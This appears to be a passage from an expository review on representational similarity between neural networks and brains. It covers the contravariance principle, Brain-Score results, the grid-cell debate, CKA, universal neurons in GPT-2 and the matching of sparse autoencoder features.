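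Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models, notes that a result from one dataset may not hold for a more unusual one. This is a particular problem when comparing vision models with language models, because the test data can include only what both pictures and text can express. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. Test sets of captioned pictures contain few such sentences, so they mostly leave out the material on which the two kinds of model would probably differ most.

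## Why would a hard task make a network resemble a brain?

The contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the smaller and less dispersed its set of solutions. Cao and Yamins proposed it in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (preprint 2021, journal publication 2024) to explain why networks trained only to classify photographs can predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's brain.

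The networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over an image, and they learn to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Nobody adjusts their weights to fit brain data. To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures, then model each recorded neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of units in one layer. They fit these models on some pictures and test them on others. Layers near the output best match inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Middle layers match V4, an intermediate stage, and early layers match V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex.

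A weighted sum of many units can fit a lot of data, so the fit has to be compared with controls. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that correspond to a different brain area all predicted the neurons less well. So did models that were given each object's correct category instead of computing it from pixels. The match must therefore involve more than the categories that the network and the monkey both recognise. But Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often predict neurons substantially better than chance, so the architecture contributes to the match as well as the training.

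### Harder tasks and smaller solution sets

Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B, as in the intersection argument. This definition makes every task harder than itself, so "at least as hard" would be more exact. The principle compares different solutions to the same task. Yamins and Nayebi contrast this with the platonic representation hypothesis, which is about networks that learn different tasks in the same world.

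Cao and Yamins imagine asking a network to tell two simple geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. Many networks could do this, including some that only measure the amount of dark area. Far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Primates can recognise objects in natural scenes, so a network that can do so too is more likely to work the way they do. Giving a network a harder task can therefore make it easier to match to a brain.

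Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology. More constraints mean fewer systems that satisfy them, other things being equal, and no experiment could show otherwise. Two other claims could be false, namely that recognising objects rules out enough solutions that the remaining ones are similar, and that evolution and training both arrived at those. Cao and Yamins treat the strength of the constraints on each species as an open empirical question.

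The principle still leads to some advice that goes against common practice. Neuroscientists often reduce a task to its simplest version and try to understand how the brain solves that before attempting anything more realistic. But a reduced task may have many different solutions, and then several wrong models will fit the data. Cao and Yamins recommend using hard, natural tasks from the start, both for training networks and for choosing what to show animals, even if the networks score lower. They accept that this makes experiments harder to control. Yamins and Nayebi suggest looking for tasks with natural stimuli that an animal can do with little training.

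The task needs to be natural as well as demanding. A demanding task narrows the range of networks that can perform it, but there is no reason to expect a brain to fall within that range unless evolution or experience shaped the brain for something similar. Chess, for example, might constrain networks a great deal and still reveal little about a monkey's brain.

Studies of small recurrent networks support the warning about reduced tasks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) examines 400 networks that learned to reproduce a time interval and groups their solutions into several types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for a single task and loss function.

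### Four evolutionary histories

Whether a competent model should look like the brain depends on how many kinds of solution are possible, and evolution may have tried only some of them. Cao and Yamins distinguish four cases.

| Case | Possible solutions | What evolution produced | Should a model look like the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One kind, which only one lineage could reach | That kind | Yes |
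| Convergent | Only similar ones | Similar solutions in distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several different kinds | One of them | No |
| Multiple | Several different kinds | More than one of them | No |

Swimming fins are an example of convergence, because they evolved in several lineages and are physically similar in the ways that matter for swimming. Unique and contingent solutions are hard to tell apart, because a biologist sees only one solution in either case. If all monkeys share a feature of visual cortex, it may be the only one that works, or they may have inherited it from a common ancestor that happened to have it. Artificial networks can help distinguish these cases because they do not descend from that ancestor.

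A match between a network and the brain is stronger evidence that the task forces a particular solution when an accidental match is less likely. Suppose we at first think it equally likely that the task forces one kind of solution or allows ten. Suppose also that the network has a 90% chance of matching the brain if the task forces the solution, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. After seeing a match, we should be 90% confident that the task forces the solution. But the design of convolutional networks is partly based on research on the visual system, and the ones in these comparisons have about as many layers as the pathway has areas. If the shared design raises the chance of an accidental match to 50%, we should be only 64% confident.

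Agreement among networks does not show that a task has only one solution either, because the solution a network finds can also depend on how it was trained. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* trained networks to solve familiar tasks while avoiding the usual solution, and they found others. Some stored a quantity in a changing pattern of activity instead of a steady one. Ordinary training runs would have suggested that the steady pattern was the only option.

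### What Cao and Yamins do not claim

Cao and Yamins expect two solutions to a hard task to be similar only in functionally relevant ways. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the principle empty if a feature counts as functionally relevant only when every solution needs it, because all solutions then share their relevant features by definition. To test the principle, researchers have to say beforehand which features they expect to match.

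Cao and Yamins also do not claim that any task has a unique solution, or that natural selection explains everything about the brain. Chance, embryonic development and the energy that neurons consume may all have shaped it too. Where such influences mattered more than performance, we may learn little about the brain from a network that does the task well. Cao and Yamins expect some mismatches between networks and brains anyway, since sorting photographs is only roughly what primates evolved to do. But one could blame almost any mismatch on a difference between the tasks.

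They add in a footnote that the method is likely to work best when networks are "just large enough" for their task. Even a simple task can tightly constrain a small network. They mention the fruit fly, which tracks its heading with a small and apparently near-optimal circuit. Large networks are a problem for the principle because they may have room for many solutions, even to a hard task.

### Which tasks are harder?

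Many pairs of tasks are unordered under Cao and Yamins's definition. In the world with four states, for example, none of the seven two-way tasks is harder than another, because a partition into one task's two groups solves that task and none of the others. Some of these tasks still have fewer solutions than others. With an unrestricted readout, four partitions can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, while five can tell state 1 from the other three. Most real tasks are probably unordered too, since a system that recognises faces may be unable to follow speech, and vice versa.

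Even the thought experiment about shapes has a problem. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories may have no output for "circle" or "triangle", so it would not solve the easier task. It can if we train a new readout on its activations, but then we have to limit the readout. With an unrestricted readout, the hardest possible task is to reproduce the image exactly, because any question that can be answered from the image can also be answered from a perfect copy. A cable can transmit a perfect copy without resembling a visual cortex.

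Limiting a network's activity can make it resemble the brain even when its task is only to copy its input. Cao and Yamins describe a network that the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained to transmit its input with as little activity as possible. Its units came to resemble the edge detectors in V1. A cable also transmits images but doesn't resemble V1, so the network's resemblance came from the limit on its activity.

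A task can be difficult for engineers without being constraining, because there can be many solutions that are all hard to find. Cao and Yamins think object recognition is hard partly because researchers tried many things that failed, but those failures don't show that there are few solutions. Among Park's city tasks, distance is harder than crossing by the definition if the readout is unrestricted, because crossings can be worked out from distances, but not the reverse. Yet crossing was the only task that the networks could not learn when trained on it alone.

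### A test with 3,400 networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on four tasks. Their networks had to remember the latest pulse on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce sine waves, or track a position from speed and direction. The researchers made the tasks harder mainly by adding independent channels. This fits Cao and Yamins's definition, since a network that can handle eight channels can also handle three. For each version, they trained 50 networks of the same size to a similar level of error, each starting from different weights.

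As the tasks became harder, the networks became more alike in their dynamics (how their activity changes from moment to moment). They also behaved more consistently on trials longer than those in training. The same happened when the researchers lengthened the delay between the two pulses, or asked for the size of the difference as well as its sign.

Huang and colleagues conclude that their results validate the contravariance principle. But the networks' weights grew further apart on harder tasks, which counts against the principle as Cao and Yamins state it, because they define dispersion by how large and variable the set of possible parameter settings is. Some of the increase may only reflect larger weights, since the measure uses absolute distances and harder tasks also changed the weights more during training. When Huang and colleagues used a form of canonical correlation to compare static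 representations, they found no consistent trend. The study therefore supports the principle for dynamics, but not for the similarity of representations that the Anna Karenina argument predicts.

Difficulty also affected how the networks learned. A network can solve an easy task mostly with the random features it starts with, but a harder task forces it to build new ones. When Huang and colleagues strengthened this feature learning without changing the task, the networks' dynamics again became more alike. Harder tasks may therefore make networks more alike partly by changing how they learn, not only by excluding solutions.

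The results for network size seem to contradict the footnote about networks that are just large enough. When the strength of feature learning was held constant, wider networks were more alike in their dynamics, weights and behaviour. In a summary with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks to researchers seeking a common solution, and smaller ones to those modelling differences between individuals. Both pieces of advice could be sound, since a larger network has more possible solutions but training may reach a narrower range of them.

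Much of the extra room in a larger network's parameter space may also make little difference to what the network does. In one experiment in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026), each added neuron brought 21 parameters. While the network was too small for its task, each added neuron increased the number of directions in parameter space needed to recover the network's behaviour by about 10.8. Once the network was large enough, the increase was 1.7 per neuron.

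### From a tautology to a theorem

Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that the original principle did not define difficulty or the size of the solution set precisely enough for mathematics. Their first theorem is about two networks that agree up to a linear map and a shift at two neighbouring layers. It shows that every unit whose nonlinear response the task uses in one network has a matching unit in the other, apart from a possible change of scale. The share of units that must match is at least

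m / d

where m is the smallest number of such units that the task requires in that layer, and d is the number of units the layer has. If a task requires 300 units and the layer has 1,000, the theorem guarantees a match for 30% of them. If the layer has 3,000 units and the task is the same, the guarantee falls to 10%. This puts a number on the worry about large networks, although the actual match could be much better than the guarantee.

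A second theorem covers minimal networks. If two of them agree up to a linear map at a late layer, the agreement spreads backwards through the earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". The exceptions make up a negligible share of possible parameter settings. However, the theorem assumes the agreement at the late layer, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that two networks can perform equally well without it.

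Applying the theorem to brains also requires assuming that brains are minimal and that learning does not lead to the exceptional settings. Yamins and Nayebi leave both questions open. They speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because these save energy. They also argue that large artificial networks may use more of their units than people suppose, because enlarging them still improves performance. If the assumptions hold, they think convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable.

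### Can different materials do the same job?

The contravariance principle is in tension with the *multiple realizability* thesis in the philosophy of mind, which holds that many different kinds of physical system can have the same kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the common example of pain, which many philosophers think could exist in creatures whose physical states have nothing in common. If so, pain cannot be identical to one type of brain state. In 1967, Hilary Putnam called it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological states have different physical bases in different creatures. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, critics have more recently questioned whether multiple realizability is as widespread as people assumed.

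Cao, one of these critics, argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that the functions of a brain limit what it can be made of. Besides sending electrical spikes, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through tissue, and to ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Other cells, called astrocytes, help regulate the connections between neurons. An artificial part would have to do all these jobs at once, and each job rules out some materials. This is the same reasoning as the contravariance principle, applied to materials instead of networks.

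Taken far enough, this would undermine the use of networks as models of the brain, because no computer could share a function that could exist only in living tissue. Cao and Yamins's argument requires that tasks determine how a system organises its activity but leave its material fairly open. In the first part of their two-part work, they therefore look for a description abstract enough to leave out much of the biology but detailed enough to run on a computer. They propose comparing a network with a brain by the same principles that neuroscientists use to compare the brains of two animals.

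Cao doubts multiple realizability mainly for whole minds. For a narrow ability under restricted conditions, Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about alternatives, because fewer functions matter. Cao uses vision networks as an example both of strong constraints from a task and of fairly successful alternative realisations. They can be both because a network can have an organisation similar to the brain's in a different material. But classifying still photographs is a narrow ability compared with everything a monkey does with its eyes, so by Cao's reasoning it should leave more room for alternatives.

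Real neural circuits can also produce the same behavior with very different settings. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) describes a study that simulated twenty million versions of a rhythm-producing crustacean circuit. Versions whose connection strengths differed by up to a factor of about a hundred produced the same rhythm. Paclet and Duprat point out that these versions may still respond differently to new conditions. In another experiment, two crab circuits that normally behaved alike behaved differently under one disturbance but not under another. This fits the contravariance principle, because a circuit that has to keep its rhythm under many disturbances has a harder task than one that only has to produce it undisturbed.

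Other critics accept that networks predict neural activity but doubt that they explain it. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, trace much of this dispute to different ideas of explanation. Some researchers want an accurate account of the causes inside the visual system, and they object that the networks do not match its structure in detail. Others are satisfied if a model shows what constraints the system is under. The contravariance principle offers the second kind of explanation. It could explain why neurons in IT respond as they do without explaining how the circuits there produce those responses.

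Networks can also fail to match the brain in ways that matter for both kinds of explanation. Colaço and colleagues cite the finding that networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. They also describe an experiment in which Sexton and Love fed recorded brain activity into a network to see whether it could still categorise objects. Even activity from early visual areas worked only when fed into a late layer, which is hard to reconcile with a neat correspondence between the network's stages and the brain's.

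## Have more capable networks become better models of the brain?

If hard tasks have only brain-like solutions, as the contravariance principle suggests, networks should predict neurons' responses better as they get better at recognising objects. They did for several years, but the trend stopped at around 70% accuracy on ImageNet. More accurate networks have since predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT) no better, and often worse. But the networks have kept becoming more like primates in which objects they mistake for one another.

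### How researchers score the match

Most of these comparisons use the method of Brain-Score, an online benchmark to which anyone can submit a network. As in the comparisons that Cao and Yamins discuss, researchers model each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the network. For IT, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) uses responses to 2,560 images recorded from 168 electrodes. Gokce and Schrimpf fit the weights on 90% of the images, test how well they predict responses to the other 10%, and repeat this ten times.

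The held-out images are essential because a layer with more units than there are training images can usually fit the responses to those training images perfectly, whatever its units represent. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows. If a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.8 for a noisy neuron, a network that reaches 0.6 scores 0.75.

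This score tests only whether the network contains IT's linearly readable features, so a network with many additional features could still score 1. Stretching some of the network's features would not affect the score either, given enough images to estimate the weights well. Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88 for IT with a single classification network, equivalent to about 77% of the variance, while the best networks on Brain-Score explain only about half.

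### The early rise

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) do. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. This looked like strong evidence that object recognition had shaped IT, but it may also have reflected the amount of training data, since there are far more labelled photographs than recordings from monkeys.

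An early Brain-Score analysis later seemed to confirm the link, finding a correlation of 0.92 between networks' ImageNet accuracy and their ability to predict activity in IT. But Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, point out that the correlation was already weaker among the best networks. A correlation across a wide range of networks can come mostly from the difference between poor networks and decent ones.

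### Where the trend broke

In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues tested 104 networks on three of Brain-Score's IT datasets and found in all three that networks became worse at predicting IT as their ImageNet accuracy improved. They found the same trade-off when they tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. It appeared in every group of networks they tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, self-supervised networks and networks trained to withstand misleading changes to their input. One network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as another with 84.9%.

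The second set of recordings covers only 95 neurons, from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces, and each monkey saw 14 pictures. But each picture appeared in many positions, so the researchers could map which parts of it excited the neurons. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons often responded strongly to the background instead.

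The 2025 paper extends the comparison to hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these, 111 classified photographs about as well as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better predictions of IT. Among the more accurate ones, Linsley and colleagues could not explain the differences in prediction by accuracy, size, depth, training data or type of architecture.

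Both papers come largely from the same group, and networks collected from a library differ in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided the second problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of images, and compared the networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. They also compared the networks' mistakes on 240 images with those of primates. Their best-fitting curves were

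neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The neural score levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural score can in principle reach a perfect 1. The exponents show how slowly that would happen. Ten times more computation removes about 31% of the remaining gap to the neural limit, but only about 13% of the gap to perfect behaviour. Halving the behavioural gap would take about 100,000 times more computation, if the curve still held that far out, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that it might not.

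Gokce and Schrimpf therefore found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The difference might come from the networks, since the most accurate ones in the library learned from much larger collections of images, and some also learned from text. Either result is a problem for the simple prediction that better performance brings a closer match to the brain. (Both groups' networks date from before mid-2025, so these results don't show how newer ones would score.)

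The lower part of the curve does fit the contravariance principle. Training on handwritten digits, a much easier task than sorting photographs, barely improved the match with the brain, while training on ImageNet improved it a lot. Adding images helped more than adding parameters. Convolutional networks had fairly high neural scores before any training. Transformers started lower and needed more data, but with enough training all the architectures reached about the same level. Equal scores don't show that the networks became alike, however, because two networks can each predict half the variance in IT, but not the same half.

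The split between behaviour and neurons resembles the earlier result that two networks can compute the same function with quite different hidden layers. Linsley and colleagues found a similar split when they asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. As networks became more accurate, they at first relied on parts of the picture more like the ones people marked, but beyond a certain accuracy they relied increasingly on other things, such as background textures. So a network may confuse the same objects as a primate does, but for different reasons.

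### Do networks that track position develop grid cells?

Grid cells allow a more specific test because their firing pattern is so distinctive. As an animal moves around, each grid cell in its entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which together form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. There is good evidence that grid cells support *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. If that task allowed only a few kinds of solution, networks trained on it should develop grid cells too.

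Several teams reported that more capable networks have become better models of the brain. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that receives the velocity of a simulated animal in a square room. The network must report the animal's position through simulated *place cells*, each of which responds most strongly near one location. The patterns in the hidden units depended on the form of these place cells and on whether the hidden units could have negative activity.

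| Simulated place cells | Negative activity in hidden units | Pattern in hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Broad response around one location | Allowed | Square grid |
| Response with a suppressed ring around it | Allowed | Irregular |
| Response with a suppressed ring around it | Not allowed | Hexagonal grid |

Their explanation treats each pattern of activity as a sum of waves across the floor. A simple bell-shaped response consists mostly of very long waves. Subtracting a wider bell curve from a narrower one adds a suppressed ring to the response. It also removes the longest waves, leaving an intermediate wavelength strongest. The hidden units can then generate the required output most efficiently with waves of roughly that length. Two such waves at right angles make a square grid, and three at 60 degrees make a hexagonal one. Ruling out negative activity favours the hexagonal grid.

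*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) challenged earlier reports of grid cells in trained networks. The researchers trained more than 11,000 networks and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit looked grid-like. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few had any such unit. None appeared when the network reported its position as coordinates or through bell-shaped place cells. Grids depended on a particular kind of place cell with a suppressed ring, and the width the researchers chose for it also determined the grid's spacing. Networks with more realistic place cells, which varied in size and responded at several locations, tracked position just as well without grids.

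Sorscher and five colleagues replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, arguing that these results agree with their theory because hexagonal grids appear when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. In a rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answer that they never objected to fine-tuning as such, but to researchers choosing implausible outputs that lead to grids and then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration. They also dispute how reliable the theory is. In a dense search of the settings where it predicts grids, only one of 1,086 runs did at least as well as the standard grid-forming setup, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did poorly.

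The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both find that the form of the output strongly affects the result, and Sorscher and colleagues also obtained hexagonal grids from a simple network that doesn't do path integration. For the contravariance principle, these findings count against the idea that tracking position is enough to make a network arrive at the brain's solution. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that tracking position is "not a sufficiently constraining task".

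Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the dispute and do not regard sensitivity to settings as fatal, since the brain could use the right settings. They are more concerned that real place cells don't seem to have the suppressed ring. Schaeffer et al. (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, likewise found that two of the theory's key assumptions about place cells probably fail in real recordings. Dorrell and Whittington also object that when networks only have to encode position, their grids do not form modules like the brain's. Adding path integration aligns the grids within a module.

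Dorrell and Whittington argue that the full system, with several modules, depends on a combination of requirements. The code must represent position precisely for a nonlinear readout, allow path integration, and keep activity low and never negative. With one cell per location, path integration is easy because the active cell and the next step determine which cell should fire next, but the code needs as many cells as there are locations. If each cell fires at several irregular places, the code needs fewer cells, but the network has to learn how every combination of active cells changes with each step. A grid module avoids both problems because its cells share one lattice, so the active cell and the next step determine which cell fires next, wherever the animal is.

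This is much like the intersection argument, since each requirement rules out a code that the others would allow. But it only partly defends the principle, because theorists found these requirements after they already knew about grid cells. The requirements explain the brain's solution but didn't predict it.

### Why better networks might not match the brain better

A defender of the contravariance principle could say that ImageNet is the wrong task. Reaching higher accuracy on the same test counts as a harder task by Cao and Yamins's definition, because any network that reaches 85% also reaches 70%. Fewer networks meet the higher standard, but the brain may not meet it. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog that a monkey has no reason to tell apart. If a monkey's visual system couldn't reach 85%, excluding the networks that fall short would not bring the remaining ones closer to that system.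 On this account, the match should improve again if networks learn tasks closer to those primates perform.

Linsley and colleagues found some evidence for this in their 2023 study, where they trained six networks to classify ImageNet photographs while relying on the parts of each picture that people had marked as useful. These networks predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the others in all three sets of recordings, so accuracy and resemblance to the brain don't have to conflict. But the extra training gave the networks direct information about how people see, so the result doesn't show that a more natural task alone would have the same effect. When Gokce and Schrimpf tried EcoSet, a dataset whose categories better reflect the objects people encounter, the estimated limit was only slightly higher than with ImageNet (0.48 versus 0.46).

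Another possible defence is that modern networks are too large for their tasks to constrain them. If so, smaller networks should match the brain better than larger ones with the same accuracy. The evidence so far does not support this. Linsley and colleagues found no effect of size among the more accurate networks, and in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments the match to the brain levelled off as networks grew but did not get worse. The scoring method also makes this defence less plausible, because features that a network has and the brain lacks do not directly lower the score.

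The score itself may also be too permissive. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this possibility because of a puzzling result from 2021, in which Nayebi and colleagues found that networks trained to track position predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in networks of this kind. They suggest that the networks scored well because their activity varied in many independent directions, which gave the regression more to work with. The usual measure of this is the *effective dimensionality*,

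(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Ten features of equal variance give a value of 10. If one of them has 100 times the variance of each of the others, the value is only about 1.2.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the prediction score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of a network's dimensionality. Two other groups found the same relationship, one in macaque vision and the other in human hearing. This is only a correlation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and networks may need many dimensions to do a hard task well. But if dimensionality does explain the scores, a defender of the Anna Karenina argument can't use it to dismiss the recent decline and still count the early rise as support. The plateau is also harder to excuse if the test is permissive, since even networks that share little with the brain should pass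 easily.

The test could also be too strict because its regression favors features with high variance. The regression that Linsley and colleagues use begins with the direction of network activity that has the highest covariance with the neuron's responses. Suppose a neuron responds to a feature that the network represents at a scale of 0.1, alongside 100 irrelevant features at a scale of 1. With 2,304 training images, chance gives each irrelevant feature a covariance with the neuron of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. Together the irrelevant features contribute a length of about 0.21 to the first direction, twice the 0.1 from the relevant feature, so that direction is mostly noise. Later steps can correct some of this, but a network's score could still fall because the features it shares with the brain have become relatively weak, even if none have disappeared. If that is the reason, scaling all the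 network's features to equal variance before the regression should recover some of the lost accuracy.

Another explanation is that networks match the brain because their features are useful for many purposes, and the particular task they learned matters little. Networks trained for different purposes should then score about equally well, as long as their training is broad enough, and networks with narrow training should score badly. Several of Gokce and Schrimpf's results fit this. Networks that learned without labels levelled off at about the same neural score as those trained to classify. Networks trained on a larger and more varied version of ImageNet followed the same curve as those trained on the standard one, whereas those trained on Places365, which contains only scenes, fell below it. Training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

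This explanation would help the Anna Karenina argument, because general usefulness is close to what the multitask scaling hypothesis says should make models alike, though it would weaken the claim that recognising objects in particular shaped IT. But it doesn't explain the later decline, because networks trained on vast collections of images and text presumably have more general features than their predecessors, yet they predict IT no better. There is also evidence that the task matters. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many visual tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 came after the one that best predicted V1, just as V4 comes after V1 in the brain. In networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, the same layer best predicted both areas, as in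 an untrained network.

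## What do models do with capacity that their tasks do not constrain?

A network can have many features that a brain or another network lacks, even if the two share every feature the network's tasks require. These extra features belong to the network's *surplus capacity*, the part of its representation that its tasks neither require nor rule out. The Anna Karenina argument doesn't cover them, because a linear readout can ignore them, so they never make a representation fail a task. Adding any units to a representation in the solution set gives another representation in the set, however many tasks there are, as long as the model has room for the units.

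### Where surplus features come from

One source of differences between networks is their random starting weights. Before training, each hidden unit already computes some arbitrary function of the input. Gradient descent changes a unit's incoming weights only if the unit's activity affects the error. If the later layers don't use a unit's output, the unit keeps its random function, which will differ from one network to the next.

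A network can also learn a feature and then stop using it. It might at first tell cows from cars by the green at the bottom of the picture, and later learn to recognise their shapes. Once the later layers give the green detector no weight, training to reduce the error won't remove it. Other features come from quirks of the data. If a photographer's watermark appears mostly on pictures of boats, a network trained on those pictures may learn to detect the watermark, which wouldn't help a network trained on other pictures. The order of the examples can also affect which features a network learns, because a feature that already reduces the error leaves less for other features to correct.

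### What private features do to CKA

To calculate how much such features lower CKA, suppose two models share k features and each also has m private ones. Over n inputs, every feature has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every other feature in either model. The shared features have scale 1 and the private ones have scale r, so the dot product of a feature with itself is n if it is shared and r²n if it is private. Both models perfectly solve their tasks, which depend only on the shared features.

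Only the k shared features contribute to the numerator of CKA, which comes to kn². Within each model, the squared dot products add up to kn² from the shared features plus m(r²n)² from the private ones. Both models have the same sum, so the denominator equals it, n²(k + mr⁴). Therefore

CKA = k / (k + mr⁴)

With two shared features and one private feature per model, the results are:

| Scale of the private feature (r) | Share of each model's variance that is private | CKA |
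|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.11 |

The earlier estimate for Park's city networks used the same formula, with k = 2 and m = 10.

Because of the fourth power, a few strong private features lower CKA much more than many weak ones. A single private feature at scale 2 brings CKA down to 0.11. But it would take 20,000 private features at scale 0.1 to bring it down to 0.5, and they would account for 99% of each model's variance. (This assumes enough inputs to make chance correlations negligible.) So CKA doesn't measure how many features two models share. To count them, researchers have to match the features themselves.

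### Matching single neurons

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet from different random starts, and they reached almost the same accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%. The paper then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features seemed to exist in only one of the two networks.

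A feature with no matching unit in another network can still exist there as a combination of units. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces while another uses five. If each unit must be matched to a different unit in the other network, the sixth face unit is paired with an almost unrelated one. They conclude that networks learn shared groups of directions, or subspaces, but divide them among their units differently.

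Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, also compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random initialization. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four networks. They then subtracted the highest correlation it reached with random mixtures of that network's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. By this test, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.27%) were universal. In GPT-2 small, the share was 4.16%.

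The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but the neurons above it are distinctive. They usually respond to something identifiable, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current word, or medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that these neurons appear early in training, over 80% remain universal at later stages, and removing them makes predictions significantly worse.

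The test puts a lower limit on the shared core but no upper limit, because two networks could have exactly the same features in rotated form and no matching neurons. It therefore doesn't show that 99% of what GPT-2 medium represents is unique to that network.

### Different features from the same model

Researchers now often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that can find features spread over many neurons. Its encoder turns a model's activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each position in the list, and it reconstructs the original vector by multiplying each direction by its number and adding the results. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few directions. Each direction counts as a feature, which people can label by looking at the texts that activate it.

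Training an autoencoder on each of two models and counting the features that match would not isolate differences between the models, because autoencoders have random starting weights too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, in the same order, and changed only the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this standard, two autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

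Because the underlying model was the same, the mismatch came entirely from the autoencoders. A match rate of 30% between two separately trained models would therefore not show that they represent different things. The unmatched features are also not all meaningless. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight, so a single autoencoder misses many features that one could reasonably attribute to the model.

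Other researchers get quite different match rates, partly because they use different criteria. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of features have a unique match across seeds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter cosine threshold but lets several features share a partner.

| Study | Autoencoders compared | What counts as a match | Share that match |
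|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 features each, on Pythia-160M | One-to-one, cosine of at least 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 features each, on Llama 3 8B | The same | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Eight times as many features as the model's width, on several models, some of them pruned | Unique match, cosine of 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.9% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 features each | Any partner with a cosine above 0.9 | 20% |
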